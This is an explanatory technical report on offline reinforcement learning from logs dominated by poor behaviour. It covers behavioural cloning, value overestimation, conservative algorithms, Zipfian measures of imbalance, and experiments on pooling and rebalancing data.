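# Learning from logs in which bad behaviour far outnumbers good: Zipfian imbalance and policy quality

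## What does it mean to learn a policy from a log of mostly bad behaviour?

Offline policy learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying actions itself. The record may come from human drivers, a factory's control system or earlier versions of the program. In many records, only a small fraction of the behaviour is competent, and standard methods then tend to produce a program not much better than the record's average. Researchers began to treat this imbalance as a distinct problem in 2022 and 2023.

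### Basic terms

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual definitions. A state describes the situation at one moment: for a car, its position, its speed and the traffic around it. An action is what the driver or program does there, such as turning the wheel two degrees to the left. Each action leads to a new state and earns a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is a rule that gives every possible action in a state some probability. A trajectory is one recorded episode from start to end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. The returns in the example below are plain sums.)

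A log is a fixed record of states, actions and rewards. The policy that produced it is the behaviour policy, written μ. It can be a mixture of policies, as in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), where each trajectory may come from a different one. The good share, p, is the fraction of trajectories that come from a high-performing policy.

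The example throughout is an imaginary log of 1,000 trajectories, each 1,000 steps long. Ten trajectories come from a good policy and have a return of 100 each. The other 990 are bad and have a return of 10 each, so the good share is 0.01 and the average return is 10.9. Of the million recorded steps, 10,000 show good behaviour. Most algorithms train by uniform sampling, in which every recorded step is equally likely to be selected. A batch of 256 steps then contains two or three good ones on average, and about one batch in thirteen contains none.

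### Cloning the log, or learning from its rewards

Behavioural cloning is the simpler way to use a log. It is ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded state as the input and the recorded action as the correct answer, and it ignores rewards. Where actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque on a joint, training minimises the squared difference (π(s) − a)² between the policy's action π(s) and the recorded action a. *Expert or not?* (2025) gives this formula and warns that cloning can do poorly when a log mixes expert and irrelevant behaviour. Even with perfect data, a small mistake can carry the policy into a state that the log does not cover, where further mistakes become likely. Levine and colleagues give the known bound. If the policy errs at a rate ε on the log's own states, its expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow as H²ε, compared with Hε if an expert could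 also label the states that the policy reaches by itself. With 1,000 steps and one error per thousand, the bound is about one mistake with the expert's labels and about 1,000 without them, which does not rule out a mistake at every step.

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) also works from a fixed log, but it uses the rewards and aims for the highest return it can get. Most of its algorithms estimate a Q-value, Q(s, a): the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. They learn it through the Bellman update, which rests on a simple identity. The value of an action now is the reward it earns now plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next:

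Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy picks there, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. For each recorded step, the algorithm computes the right-hand side from its current estimates and moves Q(s, a) towards the result. Over many passes, the effect of a late reward spreads back to the early steps that led to it. The algorithm alternates these updates with shifting the policy towards the actions with the highest Q-values. It can then combine a trajectory from A to B with another from B to C to form a route from A to C that nobody took. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, call this stitching, and plain cloning has no means of seeking it out.

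### Why unseen actions look too good

The state s′ comes from the log, but the learned policy chooses the action a′, and it may choose one that never appears in the log in that state. The neural network's Q-value for such an action is a guess, with no data to check it against. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

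Extrapolation errors can be too high or too low, but maximisation favours the high ones and so biases the value estimates upwards. Suppose ten actions in some state are all worth 10, the log contains only one of them, and the network's estimates for the other nine range from 7 to 13. A policy that maximises the Q-value will choose an action with an estimate near 13. The Bellman update then carries the overestimate into the value of the preceding step, and later updates carry it further back. A learner that could act would try the action, receive 10 and correct its estimate, but a learner limited to a fixed log cannot do this.

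Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much damage this does. They trained DDPG, a standard algorithm, offline on logs from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One log was the full million-step history of another agent's deliberately noisy training, and another was a million steps from an already trained expert. In both cases, the offline learner did far worse than the agent that had gathered the data. On the expert's log, it soon drifted to actions that the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. In a further run, two agents trained side by side on identical data, but only one chose the actions that were recorded. The other still did much worse in every trial, so neither the amount nor the quality of the data can explain the gap.

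Levine and colleagues reproduce learning curves in which an offline learner's return rises and then collapses as training continues. Larger logs generally failed to prevent the collapse. The problem has persisted, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces overestimation to updates that query unfamiliar actions. It proposes sampling actions with less uncertain values instead.

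The common remedy is to keep the policy close to the log. In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) write the general objective as maximising the estimated return minus α times a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. This is a distributional constraint of strength α. It keeps the policy's action probabilities close to the log's, so an action that is rare in the log should stay rare in the policy. A support constraint is looser and allows any action that appears in the log, however rare. Levine and colleagues point out that every policy close to a poor behaviour policy may also be poor. This drawback is serious when the log is skewed towards bad behaviour.

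### Three algorithms

Most of the experiments on imbalanced logs use one or more of the same three algorithms, which deal with unseen actions in different ways.

TD3+BC is the simplest of these methods. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) adds a behavioural-cloning term to the policy update of TD3, an existing algorithm for continuous actions. The policy is then trained to maximise λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where a smaller λ brings it closer to pure cloning.

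Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead changes how Q-values are learned. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) add a term to the training objective that lowers the Q-values of actions the current policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. They prove that if this term has enough weight, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, a lower bound on its true value, so the policy no longer chooses an unseen action only because its value is overestimated.

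Implicit Q-learning (IQL) does not evaluate unseen actions during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, estimate a state's value from the better actions recorded there. They use an upper expectile, a kind of average that weights values above it more heavily than values below it. If two equally common actions are worth 10 and 100, their mean is 55, but their expectile is 73 with weights of 0.7 above and 0.3 below, the setting in the code of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). IQL then trains a policy to copy the log's actions, with more weight on those whose Q-value exceeds the state's estimated value.

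### The D4RL benchmark

Most of the experiments run on D4RL, a collection of logs and simulators that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. The learner trains on a log, typically of about a million steps, and then acts in the simulator, which measures its return. In the best-known tasks (Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah), a simulated robot must run. For these tasks, the "random" dataset records an untrained policy, "medium" a partly trained one, and "expert" a fully trained one. "Medium-replay" keeps everything an agent experienced on its way to the medium level. "Medium-expert" mixes expert and inferior data in equal amounts. Other tasks include AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and receives a reward only at the goal, and Adroit, where a robotic hand hammers nails, opens doors and turns pens.

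Returns differ in scale from task to task, so D4RL converts them into a normalised score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A policy that acts at random scores about 0, one that matches the reference expert scores 100, and a better policy can score above 100. If the reference returns in the running example were 10 for the random policy and 100 for the expert, a policy that matched the log's average return of 10.9 would score 1.

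The first results already hinted at the imbalance problem. Fu and colleagues found that, except on Hopper, the algorithms of 2020 did roughly as well on medium-expert data as on medium data alone, although half of the mixture came from an expert. Behavioural cloning scored 36.1 on HalfCheetah's medium data and 35.8 on the mixture. On Hopper, the expert data did help, and the score rose from 29.0 to 111.9. The good share in these mixtures was one half, far higher than the 0.01 in the running example.

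Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default benchmark for offline RL. D4RL's original datasets depend on simulators that nobody maintains any more, so they regenerated the data with the Minari software library. They also published new locomotion logs, each recorded at one level of skill. On the HalfCheetah logs, plain cloning averaged 82.3, close to IQL's 83.4 and ahead of CQL (67.3) and TD3+BC (62.0). These scores come from the best point in training, which raises them for every method, and the reference expert is stronger than D4RL's, so they are not directly comparable with older figures. They still show how well cloning can do when a log is consistent. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) criticise standard benchmarks for having near-balanced policies and near-uniform coverage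 of states. Studies of imbalance therefore usually build their own skewed logs from parts of D4RL.

### Why good behaviour is rare

Good trajectories usually cost more to collect than bad ones. Hong, Kumar and colleagues give the example of driving, where most recorded journeys come from average drivers and only a few from very good ones. A company can add a million ordinary journeys cheaply, but the supply of excellent drivers stays small. The good behaviour in such a log comes as whole trajectories, because the same skilled person drove from start to finish.

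In industrial control, by contrast, operators have safety reasons to leave key settings alone. Jiang and colleagues say that near-optimal adjustments may therefore be rare, while trivial and inferior ones are common. The useful data may be only a few steps in otherwise ordinary trajectories. Jiang and colleagues model such logs with a power law, in which a few situations make up most of the record and many others rarely appear.

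The same problem arises when language models learn from their own attempts at hard tasks. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. If a model solves a mathematics problem once in a hundred tries, a log of 1,000 attempts will contain about ten successes, the same proportion as in the running example. The same policy produced both the successes and the failures, so p must mean the share of successful attempts here. Some successes may also be lucky, because a wrong argument can end in the right number.

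### What a learner should extract

In the running example, a learner should at least produce a policy with a return of about 100, since the log contains ten demonstrations of such a policy. *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, by Hong and colleagues, describes the ideal as a policy that imitates actions only from the high-performing trajectories.

Deleting the other 990 trajectories would follow that advice literally, but it leaves only 10,000 of a million steps, and a policy that strays from those ten paths has no examples of how to return. Discarding data can hurt performance even when the discarded data is worse than the rest. When Younis and colleagues cloned only the best tenth of a log by return instead of the whole log, the average score on the pen-turning task fell from 78.4 to 40.6. Bad behaviour did not dominate those logs as it does in the running example, so the result shows that losing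 data can hurt, but not whether filtering helps when 99 trajectories in 100 are poor.

The bad trajectories are also useful, because they show how the environment responds to actions that the good policy never took, and which of those actions lead to low returns. Some may contain a good stretch followed by a mistake, and a learner that can stitch might join such stretches into a policy that returns more than 100. Levine and colleagues note that if no trajectory reaches the high-reward parts of the task, it may be impossible to discover them from the log. Here the ten good trajectories do reach them, so a learner that ends up near 10.9 has failed to use information in the log.

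## How is the imbalance measured, and are real logs Zipfian?

The running example measures imbalance by one number, the good share of 0.01. Other measures track how often each state appears in a log, or how widely the returns vary. A log can be extreme on one measure and ordinary on another.

### A power law over states

According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency in a text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one. Jiang and colleagues apply this idea to the states in a log. They rank the states from the most to the least visited and assume that the state at rank x has the probability

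P(x) = 1 / (Z · x^η)

Here Z is the sum of 1/x^η over all ranks, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, and η is the imbalance exponent. Suppose the million steps of the running example fall on 1,000 distinct states. At η = 0, each state gets 1,000 visits. At η = 1, the top state gets about 134,000 visits and the last about 134, and the ten most common states account for 39% of the log. At η = 2, those ten account for 94%, and about 220 states, including the last, are each expected to get less than one visit. Many of these will be missing from the log, and reweighting cannot recover them.

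The formula does not account for the quality of the behaviour. Jiang and colleagues separately assume that rarely visited states tend to come from expert behaviour and common ones from a mixture. Their AntMaze logs fit this description by design. Every episode starts in the same area, but the robot's destination varies, and few episodes head for the one used in the test. In the standard log for the medium-sized maze, about 95,000 steps fall in the starting area and 6,000 in the target area. In the most skewed version, the counts are 90,000 and 21. Jiang and colleagues label the logs from "Easy" to "Hard+" and report these counts, but they give no fitted value of η.

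Fitting a Zipf exponent would require deciding which states count as the same. A robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every state in its log is unique. To rank the states, a researcher must divide them into cells, and different cell sizes can produce different exponents.

### Skewed states, scarce skill and rare tasks

The literature uses "imbalance" for three things that can occur separately. The first is skewed state coverage, where a log visits some states far more often than others. This can happen even when the behaviour is excellent. For example, an expert driver's log may hold many hours of motorway driving and a few seconds of a child running into the road. The second is a small share of good behaviour, as in the running example. This can occur with perfectly even coverage if good and bad drivers use the same streets equally often. The third is a long tail of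 tasks, where some tasks are common and others rare, but the behaviour in the rare ones is no better. Giving more weight to high returns may help when good behaviour is scarce, but it does nothing for a rare task that earns the same return as a common one.

Research on long tails of tasks comes mainly from online reinforcement learning, in which the learner gathers new data by acting. Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*, built three simulated environments on the same power law, with exponents from 1 to 3. In the simplest, Zipf's Gridworld, the agent must find a given object on one of 20 maps, each with 20 objects. The frequencies of maps and objects each follow a power law with an exponent of 2. The agent has to find one of the four rarest objects on one of the four rarest maps in only about one training episode in 18,000.

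An agent trained with IMPALA, a standard algorithm, succeeded in 85% of episodes when maps and objects had the same frequencies as in training. Its success rate fell to 69% when all maps and objects were equally likely, and to 24% on the rarest combinations. Rare cases hardly affect an average over the training distribution, so that average hides most of this failure.

Chan and colleagues also checked whether the agent made the skew worse by choosing its own experience. In a simpler task, with two objects in view, they compared a reinforcement learning agent with a supervised classifier. Both scored 100% on the training distribution, but on rare objects the agent scored 66% and the classifier 64%, where guessing would give about 50%. The skew in the data therefore seems enough to explain the loss, at least in that task. Prioritised replay, which repeats the steps with the largest errors in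 the value estimates, helped somewhat. On one task, it raised the rare-object score of R2D2, another standard algorithm, from 0.36 to 0.44.

In *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*, Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) gave the agent a memory of past episodes that favours unusual states. On a smaller Gridworld with ten maps and ten objects, IMPALA alone scored 88.3% on the training distribution, 41.1% when all combinations were weighted equally, and 0% on the rarest combinations. The full method scored 98.5%, 66.3% and 25.2%. The rarest group contains only four combinations, so an agent would score about 25% by mastering one of them. A plain memory, without the preference for unusual states, reached 25.0% on that group. In this test, the preference helped with moderately rare combinations but hardly at all with the rarest.

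### Return positive-sided variance

In their paper on trajectory weighting, Hong and colleagues measure the spread of returns instead of the frequency of states. Return positive-sided variance (RPSV) is the mean squared amount by which returns exceed the log's average, counting only returns above it:

RPSV = E[max(G − E[G], 0)²]

Here G is the return of a trajectory and E is the average over the log. Ordinary variance would also count trajectories with below-average returns, which offer nothing better to copy.

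The simplest case has a return of 0 for every bad trajectory and 1 for every good one. The average return is then p. Each good trajectory exceeds it by 1 − p, and good trajectories make up a fraction p of the log. Bad trajectories contribute nothing, so

RPSV = p(1 − p)²

The slope of this curve is (1 − p)(1 − 3p). It is positive below p = 1/3 and negative between 1/3 and 1, so RPSV peaks at p = 1/3, with a value of about 0.148. RPSV is zero when the log comes from a single policy, good or bad. The table also gives the average return for each share, using the running example's returns of 10 and 100.

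| Good share p | Average return | Gap between average and good return | RPSV for returns of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.9 | 89.1 | 0.0098 |
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 85.5 | 0.0451 |
| 0.10 | 19 | 81 | 0.0810 |
| 1/3 | 40 | 60 | 0.1481 |
| 0.50 | 55 | 45 | 0.1250 |
| 0.90 | 91 | 9 | 0.0090 |

A log with 1% good trajectories has almost the same RPSV as one with 90%, although a learner that only matches the average would do terribly with the first and well with the second, so RPSV does not measure how severe the imbalance is. Below p = 1/3, it falls as good behaviour gets scarcer, because it multiplies the squared gap between good and average returns by the fraction of good trajectories. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Hong et al.) defines an imbalanced log as one with high RPSV, which makes the running example less imbalanced than an even mixture. The paper also describes RPSV as a measure of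 the room for improvement, which is a better description. Raw RPSV also depends on the units of the return. With returns of 10 and 100, the running example's RPSV is 79.4 instead of 0.0098.

RPSV can be misleading even as a measure of room for improvement. If every trajectory has the same return, RPSV is zero, but a learner might still stitch parts of them into something better. It can also be high because some trajectories were lucky. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* includes an example. Hong and colleagues first mixed whole D4RL trajectories from a random policy with some from a better one, all with similar starting states, and the returns formed two peaks, roughly one for each policy. When they instead cut segments of 10 to 50 steps from such trajectories, the robot began in many different poses and at different speeds, and the returns had a long tail.

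The same policy can get a higher return from a favourable start than from an unfavourable one, so a high return in the second kind of log is weaker evidence of skill. The researchers constructed both kinds, so these examples show how a long tail of returns can arise but not how common it is in real logs.

### Coverage and average quality

In *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021) described logs as favourable if they contain either some returns far above a low average or a great deal of exploration. They assumed that an offline algorithm would copy the behaviour that had worked well. The later experiments on imbalanced logs started from the finding that standard algorithms often fail to do this.

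Schweighofer and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured a log's exploration and quality with two numbers. State-action coverage (SACo) is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the log, divided by the number in a reference log of the same size. Trajectory quality (TQ) is the average return, rescaled so that a minimally competent policy scores 0 and an expert scores 1. They built 150 logs in six simple environments and trained 6,750 policies on them with nine algorithms. Behavioural cloning worked well only where TQ was high. Value-learning methods without a constraint needed high SACo. Methods that keep the policy close to the log, such as CQL, did well if either number was high or both were moderate.

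Neither TQ nor SACo measures skew directly. If the reference returns are 10 and 100, the running example has a TQ of 0.01, but so does a log in which every trajectory returns 10.9 and none is worth copying. SACo counts each state-action pair once, however often it occurs. With 1,000 states and one action in each, logs at η = 0 and η = 1 have the same SACo because both contain all 1,000 pairs.

Entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread, does separate these two logs. Its exponential gives an effective number of states, which is the number of equally common states that would have the same entropy. This number is 1,000 at η = 0, about 180 at η = 1 and about 5 at η = 2. Schweighofer and colleagues also tried an entropy estimate and found qualitatively similar results, but kept the simple count because it is easier to interpret. Their most imbalanced mixture of policies was 20%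 expert and 80% random, far milder than the running example.

Which measure predicts success depends on the task. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) applies SACo and TQ to job scheduling and finds that coverage matters more than quality. This is partly because, in scheduling, the reward at each step matches the final objective exactly and all trajectories have the same length. The paper also measures how much data lies close to the states that a high-quality policy visits. This is useful for a skewed log, since even a million steps help little if few of them are near those states.

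### Do real logs follow Zipf's law?

Jiang and colleagues state that real offline datasets follow Zipf's law. They cite a paper on the sizes of cities and a general survey of power laws, neither of which concerns logs of decisions, and the logs in their own experiments are synthetic. Hong and colleagues use the example of average and excellent drivers to make a plausible argument about costs, but they give no counts. Fernandes and colleagues likewise assert that driving experience is Zipfian. None of these papers fits a power law to a log from cars, a recommendation system, robot demonstrations or software agents. Chan and colleagues do reproduce real counts, taken from head cameras, of the objects that infants aged 8 to 10 months saw. A few objects, such as cups and spoons, dominate, but the counts don't measure whether anyone acted well.

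The best measurements come from board games. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted positions in games played by AlphaZero agents, programs that learn by playing against themselves. In Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers, the frequency of a position fell as a power of its rank, with average exponents between 0.75 and 1.05. Chan and colleagues used much larger exponents, 2 and 3, although they describe their settings as within the range of many real-world distributions.

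Neumann and Gros explain the power law by the way games branch. In a simplified model, every turn offers b moves, the players choose at random, and no two sequences lead to the same position. After t moves there are b^t positions, each with a probability proportional to 1/b^t. Connect Four begins with seven possible moves, so in this model each turn multiplies the number of positions by seven and divides the frequency of each by seven. Frequency is then roughly proportional to 1/rank, a power law with an exponent of about 1. The exact curve has steps, because all positions at the same depth are equally common. The rules of real games and the players' preferences smooth these steps into an approximate power law.

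Skill plays almost no part in this explanation, which is consistent with the data. Random play in Connect Four and Pentago also produced a power law. Neumann and Gros cite earlier work on human Go openings that found the same exponent for amateurs and players at prestigious tournaments. They also varied the amount of randomness in the moves of trained Connect Four agents. When the randomness was low, changing it altered the exponent but not the chance of an optimal move. Adding more when it was already high made play worse without changing the exponent. The quality of the behaviour in a log therefore can't be reliably judged from its exponent.

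The rare states are also not necessarily the expert ones. In Connect Four, rare positions tend to come late in the game and are easier for a search program to solve than common ones. In Oware and checkers, pieces leave the board as the game goes on, which leads many games to the same few endings, so some late positions are among the most frequent. Jiang and colleagues' assumption suits tasks in which weak behaviour seldom gets far enough to reach the important states.

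Such a task can produce an exponential decline instead of a power law. If a weak policy gets through each of ten successive rooms half the time, the number of trajectories still going halves with each room, and about one trajectory in 1,000 gets through all ten.

Knowing the true exponent would help, because a learner that guesses it wrong can perform worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information* (2023) studies this with 400 Gridworld environments and a set of policies, each trained for one exponent. An agent with fewer policies to choose from faced a stricter trade-off between relying on its prior information and keeping its expected cost low.

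The standard D4RL logs cannot establish whether real logs are Zipfian, because researchers designed their composition too. Most are much less skewed than the logs used in studies of imbalance. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* treats the original D4RL datasets as not imbalanced, and reweighting them brought little benefit overall. Coverage in D4RL can still be uneven, though. In the standard medium AntMaze log, the starting area has about 16 times as many steps as the target area.

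To get stronger skew, Hong and colleagues mixed D4RL trajectories into datasets with 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% good data. Jiang and colleagues used 1%, 3% and 5% expert data for their running robots. Their 1% logs have 10,000 expert steps in a million, the same proportion as this report's running example. Both groups chose these shares as experimental settings and did not derive them from how often good behaviour occurs in a real log.

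## Why does imitation reproduce the majority?

When the logs contain two actions for the same state, behavioural cloning gives the more common one a higher probability, whatever return it led to. If the policy is stored as a table, each action's probability is exactly its share of the logged actions in that state.

### Counting actions

Suppose the table has a separate entry for every state at every time step. Let n(s, a) be the number of times the log shows action a in state s at that step, and n(s) the total over all actions there. Cloning chooses the probabilities π(a|s) that make the recorded actions most likely, which means maximising the sum of n(s, a) · log π(a|s) over the actions. Moving a little probability from one action to another raises this sum whenever the second action has the larger ratio n(s, a)/π(a|s). At the maximum, the ratio must therefore be the same for every action.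 Since the probabilities add up to 1,

π(a|s) = n(s, a) / n(s)

If 1,000 trajectories pass through a state and 10 of them take the good action there, the cloned policy takes it 1% of the time.

With ample data, the cloned policy also visits states as often as the log does. It begins in the same start states. If it reaches a state at some step as often as the recorded trajectories did, it also takes each action there as often as they did. The environment responds to a given state and action in the same way as before, so the next states have the right frequencies too, and the argument repeats up to the last step. Expected return depends only on how often each state and action occur at each step. The cloned policy must therefore earn the log's average return:

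V(clone) = p · V(good) + (1 − p) · V(bad) = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9

The imitating policy's expected return, V, is 89.1 below the good policy's, and more data with the same mix will not reduce this shortfall. A log ten times larger would hold 100 good trajectories and 9,900 bad ones, with the same average return of 10.9. To reduce the shortfall to 10, good trajectories would have to make up 8/9 of the log, which means 7,920 good ones alongside the existing 990 bad ones.

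Clones with the same average return can behave very differently. Suppose the good and bad policies diverge at the first step and share no states after that. The clone then takes the good branch in one episode out of 100, returning 100, and returns 10 in the others. Now suppose both policies pass through the same states throughout, and the good action earns 0.1 at each step while the bad one earns 0.01. The clone chooses independently at every step, so it takes about ten good actions in an episode of 1,000 steps. Nearly every episode returns between 10 and 12, and the chance of an episode with only good actions is 1 in 10^2000.

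### How the shortfall depends on the data

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, prove a version of this result for finite logs. They assume that each trajectory comes from an expert with probability p and otherwise from another policy, usually a worse one. The expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the policy is a table. For N trajectories of H steps and |S| possible states, the expected shortfall from cloning the whole log is, up to a constant factor, at most

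(1 − p) · (V(expert) − V(other)) + |S| · H² · log N / N

It can also never exceed H, the largest possible return. The proof compares both the expert and the clone with an imaginary policy whose action frequencies match the mixture exactly. The expert's return exceeds this mixture policy's return by the first term, which is 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 in the running example. The second term covers the error from estimating the mixture with a finite log, which shrinks to zero as the log grows.

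Cloning only the expert's trajectories has no such permanent term. Its shortfall is at most of the order |S| · H² / (pN), which shrinks toward zero as expert data grows. However, with 1,000 steps per episode and constants ignored, this bound falls below 89.1 only with more than 11,000 expert trajectories for each possible state. The running example has ten in total, too few for either bound to show whether it is better to clone the whole log or only its good part.

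The permanent term is unavoidable in the worst case. Li and colleagues construct a task in which the state never changes within an episode. One action earns 1 at every step and all others earn 0. The expert always takes the rewarding action, and the other policy always takes the same wrong one. The mixture policy picks the rewarding action with probability p at each step, so it earns pH on average over H steps. With p = 0.01 and H = 1,000, it earns 10 on average, while the expert earns 1,000. The clone's expected shortfall is at least half of the permanent term once the log has about 0.7 trajectories per state.

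### Where bad data compete with good

Li and colleagues also give two cases in which adding data from another policy does no harm. In one, the other policy is identical to the expert's, so all N trajectories count as expert data. They suggest this holds approximately when the extra data come from a learning agent that has nearly reached the expert's level.

If the other policy and the expert never visit the same state at the same step, the bound is the same as for cloning the expert's data alone, however bad the extra data is. A table stores each state separately, so bad actions in states that the expert never reaches change only entries that a successful clone never uses.

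As stated, however, this case cannot occur. The theorem requires the two policies to have no states in common at any step, including the first, but Li and colleagues' set-up starts both from the same distribution of states. The proof does not address this conflict. The result would still fail if the condition applied only from the second step. The policies that choose different actions at the first step and share no states afterwards meet this weaker condition, and the clone still earns 10.9 on average. Disagreement at one step out of 1,000 is enough to cause the whole loss of 89.1.

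Imitating a mostly bad log works if the bad trajectories start in a different place from the good ones. For example, a log might combine expert driving in one city with poor driving in another, with the test only in the first. The poor drivers then provide no competing actions on the roads used in the test.

If a worse policy starts where the expert does, it must choose differently from the expert in at least one state the expert visits. Otherwise it would reach the same states and earn the same return. For a tabular policy, the harm from bad data comes entirely from these departures, and what the bad trajectories do afterwards matters only because the clone follows them there. In principle, correcting the clone's action probabilities at the points of departure would be enough to remove the harm.

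The published version, *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* by Li, Xu and colleagues, omits the theorems for both favourable cases. It keeps the bound and the worst case, and makes the more cautious claim that pooling can help when the two data sources are similar.

### Pooling data in simulated robots and games

Li and colleagues tested pooling on four simulated robots from MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind D4RL's locomotion tasks. The expert was an agent trained for a million steps, and every learner received one of its trajectories. There were three kinds of extra data. "Replay" was the agent's full training history, about a million steps. "Noisy expert" was ten clean expert trajectories plus five in which random actions replaced the recorded ones. "Expert and random" was ten expert trajectories plus ten from a random policy. The table gives the average return of plain cloning on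 each pool, with the normalised score averaged over the four robots.

| Data for cloning | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert trajectory | 1,759 | 931 | 2,468 | 1,738 | 38 |
| With replay | 4,932 | 10,566 | 3,241 | 4,462 | 92 |
| With noisy expert | 3,259 | 5,561 | 558 | 518 | 35 |
| With expert and random | 4,316 | −14 | 3,401 | 1,189 | 51 |
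| The expert itself | 5,229 | 11,115 | 3,589 | 5,082 | 100 |

Adding the replay data raised the score from 38 to 92. The training agent reached the expert's level quickly, so most of its history was good. This pool is therefore much closer to the first favourable case than to a log with 1% good behaviour.

The noisy data lowered the average score slightly, from 38 to 35. This drop understates the damage, because the pool also contained ten more clean expert trajectories than the baseline, and the five noisy ones cancelled whatever those would have contributed. Pooling improved scores on Ant and HalfCheetah but ruined them on Hopper and Walker2d. When Li and colleagues plotted the states, the clean and noisy ones overlapped heavily for Hopper and Walker2d but only a little for the other two, which fits the idea of competing actions. Stability may also matter, because a Hopper episode ends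 when the robot falls, whereas HalfCheetah can stumble and carry on.

Replacing recorded actions also differs from recording bad behaviour, because the expert reached the states in a noisy trajectory by taking actions other than those listed. The frequency-matching argument therefore fails, and the clone's return can be far below the log's average. For this kind of corruption, Li and colleagues derive a bound that grows with the corrupted fraction times H², because mistakes compound.

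The pool with random trajectories is closer to the running example, although more than half of its trajectories are good. HalfCheetah's return dropped to −14, which suggests that the robot hardly moved, while Hopper's return came close to the expert's. One probable reason is that a randomly controlled Hopper soon falls, so its ten random trajectories add few steps, while HalfCheetah's run to full length. When bad trajectories end early, the share of good steps can be much higher than the share of good trajectories. Episode length doesn't fully explain the results, since Walker2d also falls easily and its return went down.

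A test on five Atari video games better isolates the effect of competing actions. The expert data came from the end of another agent's training, and the extra data, four times as large, came from slightly earlier. Pooling the two raised the average score from 32 to 50. When Li and colleagues replaced the actions in a quarter of the extra data (a fifth of the whole pool) with random ones, the score fell to 27. Both pools contained the same game images, so the incorrect actions must account for the drop.

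### When the policy outputs an average

A table can at least keep two competing actions apart and choose the good one occasionally. Many robot policies output a single action. Under the squared error, the best single output is the mean of the recorded actions. Suppose that 99% of the recorded actions in some state are −1 and 1% are +1:

0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (+1) = −0.98

The policy takes almost exactly the bad action every time and never takes the good one. With an even split between the two, it outputs 0, an action nobody chose. If −1 means steering left round an obstacle and +1 means steering right, 0 means driving into it. A policy that can represent several separate peaks of probability avoids this blending, but it still takes the good action only 1% of the time, which matches the table's result.

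Averaging can also occur between behaviours that never share a state. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, study demonstrations made up of several sub-policies, each in its own region of the state space. In their simplest model, the state is a single number s, and sub-policy i takes an action of about θᵢ · s. The robot has to use one slope, θ, everywhere. If the states in every region have the same average square, cloning gives

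θ = ρ₁θ₁ + ρ₂θ₂ + … + ρₖθₖ

where ρᵢ is the proportion of the data that comes from sub-policy i. With slopes of −1 and +1 in proportions of 99 to 1, the robot again learns −0.98, and it uses this slope even in states where only the +1 demonstrator has been. A table would have kept the two apart. The single slope forces them together.

For neural networks, which are much more flexible, Parekh and colleagues offer only a bound. Cloning minimises the sum of the errors on the sub-policies, each weighted by its share of the log, ρᵢ. If training stops at a total error of L, the error on sub-policy i can be as large as L/ρᵢ. With a total error of 0.02, the error is at most about 0.02 on a behaviour that makes up 99% of the log, but can be as high as 2 on one that makes up 1%. The network could therefore neglect the rare behaviour, but the bound doesn't imply that it will, and a network that drives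 the total error to zero has to learn both.

### Rebalancing the behaviours

Parekh and colleagues used a simulated robot arm to test how the proportions of behaviours in a log affect the learned policy. In one task, the arm picked up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The balanced log had 21 demonstrations for each position, and the imbalanced logs had 9 for one position and 27 for each of the others. In the other task, the arm opened a drawer or moved a slider, depending on the state of a lamp. The balanced log had 15 demonstrations of each action, and the imbalanced logs had 10 of one and 20 of the other. Ten policies were trained on each log. In all five comparisons, success on the underrepresented behaviour was significantly lower than with balanced data. These imbalances are mild, since even the rarest behaviour made up 14% of the demonstrations.

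Repeating the rare demonstrations until every behaviour had equal weight mostly restored the performance achieved with the balanced log. Success stayed significantly lower only for the block on the right, where a switch was often in the arm's way. This was probably because the nine demonstrations contained too little variety, however often they were repeated.

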